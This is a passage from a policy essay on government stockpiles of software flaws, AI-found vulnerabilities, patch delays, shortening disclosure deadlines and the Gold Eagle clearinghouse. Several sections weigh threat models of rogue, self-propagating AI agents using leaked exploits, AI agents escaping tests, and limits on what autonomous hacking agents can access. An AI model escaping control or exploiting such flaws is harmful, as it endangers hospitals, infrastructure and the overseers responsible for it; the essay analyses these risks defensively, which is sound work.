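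Experimental results are more mixed. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models weaker than the best could find real flaws that AI had already discovered in eight software projects. Together the models found most of the flaws, but no single run found most of them. Running several different models worked better than running one model repeatedly, because the flaws they missed only partly overlapped. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), researchers tested models on six flaws linked to Mythos and told them which file to search for each one. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the Chinese model Kimi K2 found none. So in May, at least, other models could still fail to find a flaw that the strongest model had found.

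### What remains of the American lead

The advantage of early access to a closed model doesn't last long. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, came out four months after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos. It built complete exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos. Across security tests, downloadable models match the scores of closed ones about eight months later. If the NSA uses Mythos to find a flaw that "nobody but us" can find, others may therefore be able to find it within a year.

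The skill needed to find an ordinary flaw has fallen even further. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in an add-on used by more than 40,000 websites, a much easier target than Windows or an iPhone. But Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 different finders credited in public records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70 percent of the credits went to people with no earlier credit. Some finders are criminals. Rowe (2026), in *Google Reports a First*, writes that in May Google reported the first known case of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit.

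It is harder to say how much of this applies to a state's stockpile. The best evidence of duplicates comes from Linux, whose code anyone can give to a model, whereas about 60 percent of the flaws in RAND's collection were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's. A flaw that takes unusual mathematics or special equipment to exploit may also stay exclusive for years. Nobody outside the government can measure *c* for its current stockpile. But 5.7 percent is almost certainly far too low for flaws that an agency found by running a model on widely available code.

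### Smaller stockpiles, or just younger ones

Green argues that AI patching will leave governments with fewer exploits, which would affect police as well as spies. Ofonagoro explains that governments have turned to hacking tools where encryption keeps them out of a suspect's phone. With fewer flaws to exploit, agencies would lose access to such phones even if encryption did not improve. But Green is an academic cryptographer, so this is an outsider's forecast, not an admission from an agency or an exploit seller.

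The public data don't yet show the supply of flaws running out. Lbath and colleagues see no sign of this in the code whose age they could establish. Companies are also writing new software with AI, and some of it will have new flaws.

A stockpile could lose flaws faster without getting much smaller. The simplified calculation used earlier to illustrate Healey's estimate assumed that a government adds 36 flaws a year, uses up half its stock and loses a quarter of the rest to discovery, which gives a total of about 58. If it lost 80 percent of the rest instead, only a tenth of the stock would survive each year and the total would settle at 36 ÷ 0.9, or 40. Only four of the 40 would be more than a year old, compared with about 22 of the 58. If AI also helped the government find three times as many flaws, the total would rise to 120.

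The losses would also be uneven. Suppose 25 of a government's 50 flaws are easy for AI to find, with a yearly discovery rate of 80 percent, and the other 25 are hard, with a rate of 5 percent. Outsiders would find about 21 flaws in the first year but only five in the second, because most of the easy ones would already be gone. The remaining collection would be smaller, but it would actually come close to "nobody but us".

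### A leak matters less, and secrecy protects less

Faster rediscovery weakens one part of the stockpile argument, because an old copy of a stockpile is of little use if most secret flaws last only months. The Shadow Brokers released their Windows exploits in April 2017, about four years after the date Schneier gives for the theft. If other people found half of the remaining flaws each year, they would have found about 94 percent by then. A rogue agent that found the files would mostly get exploits it could have built from public information.

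A researcher who finds a flaw will usually report it so that the software's maker can patch it, but a rival spy agency, a criminal or a rogue AI agent looking for ways into more machines probably won't.

Suppose that four out of five finders report what they find. If a government holds 50 secret flaws and others rediscover 5.7 percent of them each year, someone will find one and not report it about once every two years. At 50 percent, this happens five times a year. The government will usually not know which five flaws were found, and by keeping them secret it leaves its own hospitals and power companies open to attack by whoever else has them. This danger would remain even if agencies and their suppliers guarded their exploits perfectly.

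A high rediscovery rate also lowers the stakes of each decision about disclosure. If other people find half of all secret flaws within five months, disclosing a flaw gives up a few months of spying, rather than the years it might once have given up. But disclosure also brings the patch forward by less, since somebody else would probably have reported the flaw before long. Whether the earlier patch is worth having depends on how many machines get it, and how soon.

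## Whether disclosure makes computers safer

A patch protects people only if they install it before somebody attacks them. The best-documented case is EternalBlue, the main exploit behind WannaCry, because the NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw.

Former officials told the Washington Post in May 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had warned Microsoft after learning that someone might have stolen the exploit. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. Computer owners therefore had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya.

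Many organisations had not installed Microsoft's patch when the WannaCry worm spread in May 2017. Britain's National Audit Office found that the NHS's IT agency had told trusts to install it in both March and April. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available.

The NSA's late warning probably still prevented a lot of damage, since without it there might have been no patch when the exploit leaked. An earlier warning would have prevented more. Suppose one owner in ten never installs a patch, and the number of other vulnerable machines halves every month (both rates are invented). Of the 400 million machines vulnerable before the patch, 130 million would still be vulnerable two months later, about when WannaCry appeared. If the patch had come out three years earlier, only the 40 million machines whose owners never install patches would have remained vulnerable,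 and some of those owners would have bought new computers by then. But 40 million is still four times the minimum for an elite exploit.

An earlier patch might also have led to an earlier worm. Conficker began spreading in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited. But in 2017 no worm appeared in the month between the patch and the leak, so the leak of a working exploit seems to have helped attackers more than the announcement of the patch did.

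### From a report to an installed patch

Whoever finds a flaw reports it to the software's maker. The maker has to reproduce the problem, write a fix and test that it doesn't break anything else. Often the maker's customers are other companies, which must build the fix into their own phones, routers or business software before the owner of a device can install it. The owner then has to hear about the fix and find a time to restart the machine, which is easy for a laptop but hard for a hospital's servers.

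Tim Willis works at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. According to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, he was concerned about the delay in passing fixes from one company to another. For users, a flaw is fixed only "when they download the update and install it on their device". Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would publicly name the affected product about a week after each report but withhold the technical details. Companies further down the supply chain would then know that a patch was coming.

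The last stage, installing the patch, can take months even when the danger is clear. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that flaws already known to be under attack take a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). At that pace, most of the affected machines would still be vulnerable to a worm that arrived 59 days after the patch, as WannaCry did.

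### What a patch tells attackers

A patch changes the program where the flaw was, so attackers can compare the old and new versions to learn where to look.

This comparison used to take a specialist days or weeks, which gave owners a head start. In *Policy and Disclosure*, the latest statement of Project Zero's rules, Silvanovich (2026) now assumes no delay and calls this assumption "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior".

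Records of real attacks are more mixed. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 flaws that attackers exploited between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attackers exploited 36 percent of them within a day of publication and another 49 percent within 30 days. But *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026), which uses the US government's list of exploited flaws, reports a median gap of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation, and a gap of more than a year for 47 percent of the flaws. Official confirmation can come long after the first attack, so Heaton's figures probably overstate the delay. They still suggest that attackers often exploit old flaws, which would be hard if owners patched promptly.

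A simple comparison shows when disclosure leaves fewer machines open to attack. It does so if

share of machines still unpatched × chance that attackers use the published flaw

is smaller than the chance that someone hostile gets the flaw while it is secret.

If 30 percent of machines lack the patch for an attractive flaw when attacks could begin, and there is a 50 percent chance that attackers use the flaw, disclosure exposes 15 percent of machines on average. If outsiders rediscover 5.7 percent of secret flaws a year and one finder in five keeps quiet, the chance that a hostile finder gets the flaw within two years is only about 2 percent, so secrecy is safer. If they rediscover 50 percent a year, that chance rises to about 15 percent, which matches the exposure from disclosure, so any risk of a leak makes disclosure safer.

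Attackers ignore most ordinary flaws. If they exploit only 1.4 percent of these flaws, disclosing one exposes an average of 0.4 percent of machines, which makes disclosure safer than secrecy even at the lower rediscovery rate.

A spy agency that finds a flaw and keeps it secret will usually break into far fewer machines than criminals will with a published one. This favours secrecy, although the comparison is of the number of machines broken into, not the damage done. But most secret flaws become public eventually, and owners then have to hurry to patch them anyway, so secrecy often only postpones the danger.

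A rogue agent's easiest way into a computer may be a published flaw that the owner has not patched, and the prototype worm could already use such flaws. Disclosure would reduce the danger from such an agent only as fast as owners installed patches.

### Machines that never get a patch

People keep using old products after companies stop writing patches for them. A hospital scanner or a factory controller can outlast the software it runs on by many years, and replacing that software may mean replacing the whole machine. Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, quotes an abstract in which the former White House adviser Melissa Hathaway counts unsupported systems among the growing risks from AI that finds flaws.

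Late disclosure makes this problem worse. Microsoft supported Windows XP until April 2014, so if the NSA had disclosed the EternalBlue flaw in 2012, XP computers would have received the patch through ordinary updates. Instead, Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017 without including XP, and released an emergency patch for XP only once WannaCry was spreading. However, few of the machines that WannaCry infected ran XP.

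If a product no longer has a maker to fix it, publishing a flaw in it helps attackers and gives owners no patch. Owners could still disconnect or replace the machine, but only if they knew they needed to. Britain exempts flaws in unsupported products from its equities process. The exemption is understandable, since there may be nobody to write a patch, but it means the process doesn't consider whether to warn owners.

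### The flood of 2026

By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year. Another tracker had counted 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks these figures, notes that part of the long-term growth comes from more organisations being able to issue official flaw numbers. The site had counted about 58,000 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, so the monthly pace since then has been more than double the earlier average.

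VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of published flaws, and that this share has stayed steady. At that rate, they would exploit about 1,400 of this year's flaws. If the share holds while the total doubles, the number exploited doubles too. The number may also rise for the 2026 flaws, since many have been public for only a few weeks.

Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws that AI finds. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that about 1 percent of these flaws had been exploited. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding.

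The same review criticises how few of Anthropic's findings have led to fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes.

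VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some interest in a harsh verdict. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's and found that Anthropic counts 629 flaws as patched, including many that maintainers have fixed but the ledger doesn't yet mark as fixed. By these counts, maintainers have fixed between 4 and 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. The figures leave out flaws that large companies find in their own products with Anthropic's models and fix without telling anyone. Anthropic's whole programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

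Checking the reports causes some of the delay. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company can't review its findings fast enough. It now sends some of them unchecked to projects that ask for them, which moves the work to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 such reports by early November. They judged that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were low severity. Since 26 October, curl has required low- and medium-severity flaws to be reported publicly, so those flaws no longer have a period of secrecy.

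It seems to help to check each finding before reporting it. KIberblick runs a small scanning project that does this, and says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 flaws it reported. But checking takes time, and checking 38,000 findings as carefully would require a very large staff.

Computer owners also have more patches to install. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft set a monthly record for fixes in June and broke it in July by fixing 622 flaws at once. It also reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found.

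In the week from 12 November, outages hit Microsoft's email and office services, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. Many people, including Senator Mark Warner, blamed hurried patching. But the research chief of Downdetector, which tracks outages, saw "a bit of a coincidence" (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions, and that the White House saw no sign of an attack. Hochstein (2026) reviewed the coverage in *Incidents in the news* and found that only the NSA's outage was explicitly tied to work on vulnerabilities.

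The evidence that patches caused most of these outages is therefore weak. But an airline or bank that believes they did may test its next patch for longer before installing it, which would leave its machines vulnerable for longer.

It is unclear whether the flood will continue. Hendrix and Faler cite a report that Linus Torvalds sees signs it has peaked, but also a warning from a security chief at Anthropic that there won't be time to patch critical infrastructure. Both could be right, because Torvalds is talking mainly about Linux, whose maintainers are unusually well organised.

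### Do a few dozen secret flaws matter?

People published an average of about 316 software flaws a day in 2026 up to mid-November. A stockpile of 50, roughly Healey's 2016 estimate, is less than four hours' worth at that rate. If the US disclosed its whole stockpile, most system administrators probably wouldn't notice the increase.

The number of flaws is a poor measure of danger. EternalBlue, for example, exploited only one. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, a study for Microsoft (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws with a large impact. Governments stockpile flaws that work well on important targets, so their stockpiles probably contain far more of these flaws than their size would suggest.

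Attackers used only about five elite zero-days in 2025, by Halstead and Righetti's preliminary count. If a government held two more, patching them might do more to prevent a large worm than patching thousands of ordinary flaws.

Disclosing most of a stockpile would do little to prevent worms, because many state exploits probably work only on a single phone model or an obscure router, or need the victim to open a web page. Disclosure would help most with the few flaws that could support a worm, but attackers would also be most eager to exploit those once a patch appeared. An agency that discloses such a flaw needs to make sure that computer owners notice the patch among the hundreds of others that month. In January 2020 the NSA let Microsoft publicly credit it with finding a serious Windows flaw and urged everyone to install the patch, which attracted far more attention than an anonymous report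 would have.

### From 90 days to 30

Researchers who report a flaw usually set a deadline and publish the details when it passes, whether or not there is a patch. Without a deadline, a company could leave a flaw unpatched indefinitely without its customers knowing. For years the usual deadline was 90 days. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a company released a patch in time, its customers had another 30 days to install it before the details came out.

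On 13 November 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. It now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them in nearly all cases, and will cut the wait to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar change for flaws reported from January 2027. Anthropic will publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, instead of the current 90. It will still allow more time for flaws in critical infrastructure and those that require a change to an internet standard.

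The main argument for shorter deadlines is that flaws no longer stay secret for 90 days. Anthropic reports that other people are rediscovering the same flaws more often, so a long deadline may mostly hide the danger from the people who need to protect themselves. Silvanovich adds that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so negotiating over each one is impractical.

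Deadlines seem to make companies fix flaws faster. Project Zero reported in 2022 that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Other changes in those years may also have contributed, and the team sends most of its reports to large companies with full-time security staff.

The companies that receive most of Project Zero's reports warned that a sudden change would give attackers the details of unfixed flaws. The companies might also fix a minor flaw with a deadline before a worse one without a deadline, or stop trying to meet deadlines they were bound to miss. Because of the first concern, Silvanovich phased in the change over more than a year.

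Small open-source projects may find it hardest to keep up. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that some serious flaws Anthropic reported have remained unpatched past the earlier 90-day deadline. Anthropic is giving those maintainers 30 more days and will then publish the flaws. If maintainers can't meet a 90-day deadline, a 30-day one may just make more unpatched flaws public. Anthropic tries to prevent this by suggesting a patch where it can and agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

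Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether secrecy is still useful after a patch comes out. Anthropic will still wait before releasing full technical details, but for 30 days instead of 45. Silvanovich thinks such a wait gives people a false sense of security, because attackers can work out the details from the patch almost immediately. Skilled attackers with good AI models probably can, but a delay may still slow down others, and it does little harm to defenders if they can install the patch without knowing the details.

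The American equities board, by contrast, does only one review a year of the flaws it has kept secret. Both groups of researchers now think that 90 days is too long to keep most flaws secret, even when the maker is already working on a patch, and nobody is working on a patch for a flaw that the government has kept to itself. The board could fairly say that its best flaws are harder to find than those AI finds in open-source code, but it would need evidence that this is still true.

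## Proposals for changing disclosure policy

Most of the well-known proposals for disclosing more flaws date from 2014 to 2018, when reformers worried about spies, criminals and, after WannaCry, worms. Proposals from 2026 respond to the number of flaws that AI finds. None of the people proposing more disclosure seems to have had rogue agents in mind. Some researchers have advised states on the danger of losing control of military hacking agents, but their advice isn't about disclosure.

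| Proposal | What it would change | Made with AI in mind? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapt the equities process to AI-found flaws | How the government weighs disclosure against secrecy (premise 6) | Yes, but not rogue agents |
| Repair software faster | How many machines disclosure leaves exposed (premise 6) | Yes, but not rogue agents |
| Disclose everything | Whether states have secret flaws at all (premise 1) | No |
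| Disclose flaws that suit worms | Whether elite exploits can leak (premises 2 and 3) | No |
| Limit how long flaws stay secret | How much a thief can take (premise 2) | No |
| Warn makers after a suspected theft | How long a leaked exploit stays useful (premise 4) | No |
| Put the process into law | Who oversees the decisions (premise 6) | No |
| Guard stockpiles and contractors better | How often exploits leak (premise 2) | No |
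| Restrict what autonomous agents receive | Whether a state arms an agent it may lose (premise 4) | Yes, including agents that escape control |

### Adapting the process to the flood

Healey and Daniel made the most direct case for reform in September 2026, arguing that the equities process should change because AI is finding so many software flaws. They also pointed out that the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the software's makers.

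With thousands of flaws to consider, the board would need general rules instead of a discussion of each one. It might disclose anything that a commercial AI model can find, because others will soon find it too. Or it might let agencies keep whole categories of flaws without a vote, which would make the process faster and the stockpile bigger. So replacing the current process wouldn't necessarily lead to more disclosure. General rules could also miss the rare flaw that suits a worm.

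Melissa Hathaway's article, whose abstract Schneier posted in June, focuses on repair. Hathaway calls for governments, software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency-response organisations to coordinate large-scale patching, and for sustained investment in automated repair. This would help with the main weakness of disclosure, which is that many owners don't have the patch when attacks begin. But companies would still have to test automated repairs before using them on a hospital's servers, and more repair capacity wouldn't fix flaws that the government hasn't disclosed.

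Faster repair would also remove many of the known flaws that a rogue agent could exploit. The total danger would fall, but a leaked zero-day would become more valuable to the agent because the agent would have fewer other ways to break into systems.

### Disclosing everything

In 2014 Dan Geer, the security chief of the CIA's investment arm, In-Q-Tel, proposed that the US buy up the world's supply of software flaws and publish them all, offering sellers ten times any competing bid. This would end the American stockpile and devalue everyone else's, since a secret flaw is worth little once the software's maker has patched it.

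Geer recognised that the plan depends on how many flaws there are. Fixing one flaw is a real improvement in a program that has six, but makes no noticeable difference in one that has 6,000. He thought flaws were rare enough for the plan to work.

The discoveries of 2026 suggest he was wrong about ordinary flaws, but elite exploits are still rare. Halstead and Righetti counted about five elite zero-days used in attacks in 2025. The highest advertised price is $7 million, so buying five a year at ten times that price would cost $350 million, a little over twice what US Cyber Command budgeted for its cyber weapons in fiscal 2025. The actual cost could be much higher, because such high prices would attract more sellers, and AI now lets them find flaws in bulk.

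The government could also disclose the flaws it already has without buying any more. One objection is that software makers are too busy to fix them. ProPublica obtained internal records showing that Microsoft plans to eventually fix the "moderate" flaws that Mythos found. The records don't mention low-severity flaws. Delaying fixes for lesser flaws is normal in the industry, but it has become riskier because Mythos can combine several of them into a serious attack. The objection is weaker for state stockpiles, which are small and probably contain many flaws serious enough to be fixed first. A stronger objection to full disclosure is that the government would lose intelligence.

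### Disclosing the flaws that suit worms

A narrower rule would require the government to disclose only the flaws that could support an elite exploit. An agency could keep such a flaw secret only with a cabinet member's signature and for a fixed period. This rule doesn't seem to have a prominent advocate, but it follows naturally from Halstead and Righetti's finding that elite exploits are the main bottleneck to destructive worms.

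The flaw behind EternalBlue would have qualified. The rule would have to cover flaws that agencies buy under non-disclosure agreements, or agencies could avoid it by buying flaws instead of searching for them.

Spies and worm-makers look for many of the same features in an exploit. One that needs no click from the victim is ideal for entering a foreign ministry unnoticed. A spy needs to enter only a few machines, but if the ministry uses the same software as everyone else, the exploit will also work on millions of others. Even if the rule covered only a handful of flaws, the NSA might therefore lose some of its best sources.

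Modern exploits complicate the rule further because they often combine several flaws, none of which would qualify alone. The board would have to judge the whole chain. But it might need to disclose only one flaw, since patching that one would break the chain, at least until the agency found a replacement.

### Time limits and early warnings

Under a retention limit, agencies would normally use a flaw briefly and then disclose it, an option Daniel raised in 2014. In 2018, the German policy researcher Sven Herpig proposed a government process that treats retention as temporary. Under the American charter, a flaw the board decides to keep stays secret until the board reverses its decision. With an automatic limit, the software's maker would learn of the flaw on a set date unless the agency won a new vote to keep it secret.

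A time limit on keeping flaws secret reduces how many a thief can take. The simplified stockpile used earlier gains 36 flaws a year and levels off at about 58, but with a six-month limit it could never hold more than 18. A limit also leaves less time for outsiders to rediscover a flaw while it is still secret. If they find half of all secret flaws each year, the chance that they find a given flaw is 29 percent within six months and 75 percent within two years. Six months would still be about six times as long as Project Zero's planned 30-day deadline.

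A six-month deadline suits intelligence operations poorly, however. An agency might spend most of that time preparing to enter one network. It might also rush to use an exploit against as many targets as possible before the deadline, giving more of them a chance to record and copy it. Counting the six months from the first use would protect the preparation time, but unused flaws could then stay secret indefinitely.

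Another proposal is for agencies to warn the software's maker as soon as they suspect that an exploit has been stolen. The NSA did this with Microsoft in 2017, but the published charter requires an emergency review only when an agency learns that someone is exploiting the flaw.

If the NSA had warned Microsoft in August 2016, when the Shadow Brokers first posted files, and Microsoft had released the patch in mid-October, owners would have had seven months to install it before WannaCry instead of two. At the invented patching rates used earlier, about 43 million machines would still have been vulnerable, instead of 130 million.

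The Shadow Brokers' first files concerned routers and firewalls, and the NSA may not have known that its Windows exploits had also been stolen. An agency that warned makers whenever it suspected a theft would lose some exploits to false alarms. That loss is probably acceptable, since the agency would give up only flaws that somebody else may already have. The larger problem is that an agency must notice a theft before it can warn anyone, and the CIA and Trenchant both learned of theirs from outsiders.

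A rogue agent would most likely get a state exploit by picking up one that has leaked. An early warning would also help in this case, because with the patch already on most machines, the agent could spread to far fewer machines.

### Putting the process into law

Five days after WannaCry began, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the PATCH Act. The bill, which never passed, would have written the review board into law, made the secretary of homeland security its chair, and provided for reports to Congress and checks by inspectors general.

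A statute would stop a president from quietly reversing the preference for disclosure. But the PATCH Act would have changed who made the decisions without guaranteeing more disclosure, because it left the board to decide whether, when and how to share each flaw. A detailed law might also become outdated. If Congress had written the board's procedures into law in 2017, it would probably have to amend them now to deal with thousands of flaws found by AI.

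### Guarding what remains

Better security for stockpiles is the easiest reform to agree on, because agencies would give up little intelligence by adopting it. The CIA's investigation after the Vault 7 leak already showed which basic protections were missing.

Contractors are harder to regulate. The government could require suppliers to meet the same standards as its own agencies and to report any loss immediately. Large defence companies can afford this, but many exploit developers are small firms, and strict rules might drive some of them away. Losing them would conflict with the Atlantic Council's advice, reported by Uren, to strengthen the American supply of exploits.

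Security rules also can't stop a victim from copying an exploit used in an attack, and they offer little protection against a trusted manager like Peter Williams. But they are the main remedy for target lists, because patches can't make those harmless. Agencies could, for example, delete old entries. The newest entry in the Shadow Brokers' first list was from August 2010, so if the NSA had deleted entries after two years, a thief in 2013 would have found none of them, except perhaps in a forgotten copy.

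### Exploits for autonomous agents

Dubber and Lazar, who want states to keep autonomous cyber weapons from spreading, are the reformers who come closest to dealing with rogue agents.

The main American rules on autonomous weapons don't apply to these agents, because the Pentagon's 2023 directive exempts cyber capabilities. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires that AI systems adopted for national security be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The memorandum also directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. It sets a general standard of control but doesn't specify which exploits an agent may have.

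A rule might let agents use only exploits that the government could accept losing, and require a person to approve each new target. The equities board could also treat any exploit given to an agent as likely to leak and review it sooner.

Commanders may object that waiting for approval removes the speed that makes an autonomous agent useful. They may also object that rivals will not accept the same limits, and it would be hard to check whether they had. But rivals' acceptance matters less here than it would for a treaty, because a state that limits what its own agents carry protects itself from losing control of them, whatever its rivals do.

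### The case for keeping some flaws secret

The first argument for retention is that agencies would lose intelligence by disclosing the flaws they exploit. Richard Ledgett, the recently retired deputy director of the NSA, argued in 2017 that disclosing every flaw would be unilateral disarmament. He wrote that hacking tools protect troops in war zones and help to disrupt terrorist plots. If an agency has only one way into a hostile government's network and the software's maker patches it, the agency may wait years for another. The alternative may be to recruit a human source, who could be imprisoned or killed.

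Disclosure can also expose operations that have already ended. A foreign government that keeps records of its network traffic can search them to find out whether the newly published flaw was used against it, and perhaps by whom. It might then recognise other tools from the same team.

Keeping a flaw secret can even help defenders. An agency that uses it to get into a foreign hacking unit's computers may learn what that unit plans to attack and which exploits it has. Daniel argued in 2014 that keeping a flaw might help the government discover more dangerous ones.

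There is no sign that rivals would follow an American decision to disclose more. China's reporting rule gives its intelligence services early access to new flaws, and nothing suggests that they refrain from using them. Uren argued in April 2026 that the NSA and Cyber Command need access to every American AI company's models, because nobody knows which will be best at hacking next. On this view, the US should try harder to keep up.

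The comparison with disarmament is imperfect, though, because destroying a missile leaves a rival's arsenal unchanged, while disclosing a flaw keeps any rival who had found the same flaw from using it. Disclosure also protects the country's own hospitals and companies. The US can get these benefits without China's agreement, but it gives up some spying that China will continue.

If police can't hack individual phones, governments may press harder for companies to weaken encryption for everyone. That would probably be worse for security than police hacking, because a deliberate weakness affects every user and can't be patched. In February 2016, the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software that would help unlock the San Bernardino gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after the FBI bought a way in from someone else. Pressure on companies may grow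 if AI shrinks the supply of exploits, as Ofonagoro reports it could.

In the 2014 paper *Lawful Hacking*, Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau preferred targeted hacking to built-in weaknesses for this reason, but they also wanted police to report flaws to the software makers by default. Patches take time to write and install, so police could often use a flaw for a while after reporting it. The argument from encryption therefore supports police hacking, but not keeping flaws secret for years.

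Governments might also need to hack other people's machines to stop a rogue, self-propagating agent. Healey recalls a similar operation, in which the US Justice Department obtained a court order allowing police to enter victims' computers and remove malware after a Chinese-linked group broke into tens of thousands of machines. However, the FBI got in through access the hackers had left behind, without using a secret flaw. The example shows that governments may need the legal power to enter infected machines, but it is weak evidence that they need a stockpile of exploits to do it.

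The case for keeping an exploit secret is strongest when the exploit works on a few kinds of device, needs careful targeting and gives access to something important. The case is much weaker for a flaw in software that hundreds of millions of people use, especially if someone else could find the flaw and turn it into a worm.

### Gold Eagle

The Trump administration has tried to speed up patching without changing the equities process. On 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, directed the Treasury Department to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The clearinghouse is meant to find and check flaws, stop organisations duplicating one another's searches, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches. The order also directs agencies to make defensive tools easier to get for rural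 hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which often have few security staff.

The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July and said it had already begun collecting flaws from across industries. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the platform that receives them. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws to fix first and try to patch them without disrupting the companies that install the patches. At the launch, officials were still building a way to distribute the information without leaks.

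For *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) interviewed experts who thought the government's promises were overblown, though the programme might help organisations decide what to patch first. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, complained that the order does not address how AI-found flaws reach defenders. This criticism is slightly too harsh, since the order does mention distributing patches, but it gives no procedure or deadline.

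The clearinghouse's funding and legal basis are also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested fiscal 2027 funding for it. A senior official told The Record that the project would be "fundamentally challenged" without a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, which was due to expire in September. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues in *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026) that companies will hesitate to take part unless Congress protects them from lawsuits over what they share. It also thinks the government lacks enough specialists to judge which flaws are most dangerous.

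In his July essay, published the day after the launch, Healey gives a more general reason for doubt. He calls government bureaucracies the least agile organisations on the planet and advises defenders to depend on them as little as possible. But he also expects AI defences to miss much of the equipment in factories and hospitals, which large technology companies don't run. A public body that helped the owners of such equipment might do some good even if it were slow.

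Under the order, the Treasury must consult the NSA about the clearinghouse, and the NSA's director decides which AI models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

The order doesn't mention the equities process or say what should happen to flaws that the NSA finds during those 30 days. Unless an exemption applied, the board would have to consider them. A disputed case can take several weeks, so the NSA could still be waiting for a decision when outside companies start finding the same flaws. Pete Hegseth, whose department includes the NSA, promised at the launch to "relentlessly patch vulnerabilities", but neither he nor the order explained whether that includes the ones the NSA uses.

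A company that reports a flaw to Gold Eagle may also wonder whether the NSA will exploit it before a patch is ready. There is no public evidence that the agency has done so. The NSA does defensive work too, and Inside Privacy reports that it joined American, British, Dutch and Japanese security bodies in issuing guidance on 15 July as part of a push for coordinated disclosure. But Gold Eagle needs companies' trust because, unlike China's reporting rule, it is voluntary. A clear rule against offensive use of its reports would probably persuade more companies to take part.

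Gold Eagle also creates a new collection of unpatched flaws. FDD warns that it will become a high-value target and wants strict access controls and continuous monitoring from the start. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about concentrating sensitive data in federal systems.

The size of the collection depends on how quickly flaws are fixed. If Gold Eagle received 1,000 flaws a month and each took three months to fix (both figures are invented), it would hold 3,000 unfixed flaws at any time. Cutting the repair time to one month would reduce that to 1,000. Faster repair would therefore make a theft less damaging, as well as helping users directly.

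The thief could also be an AI agent working inside the system. Gold Eagle uses AI to find and fix flaws, and officials said it would use Mythos. If those agents can read the whole collection, a mistake like the ones that let agents escape from tests in 2026 could expose thousands of flaws at once. Giving each agent access only to the flaw it is working on would limit how many a mistake could expose.

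### When companies hold the secrets

Software companies and security researchers have long known about flaws before the public does. AI companies now also have to decide what to do with discoveries that could affect nearly everyone who uses the internet.

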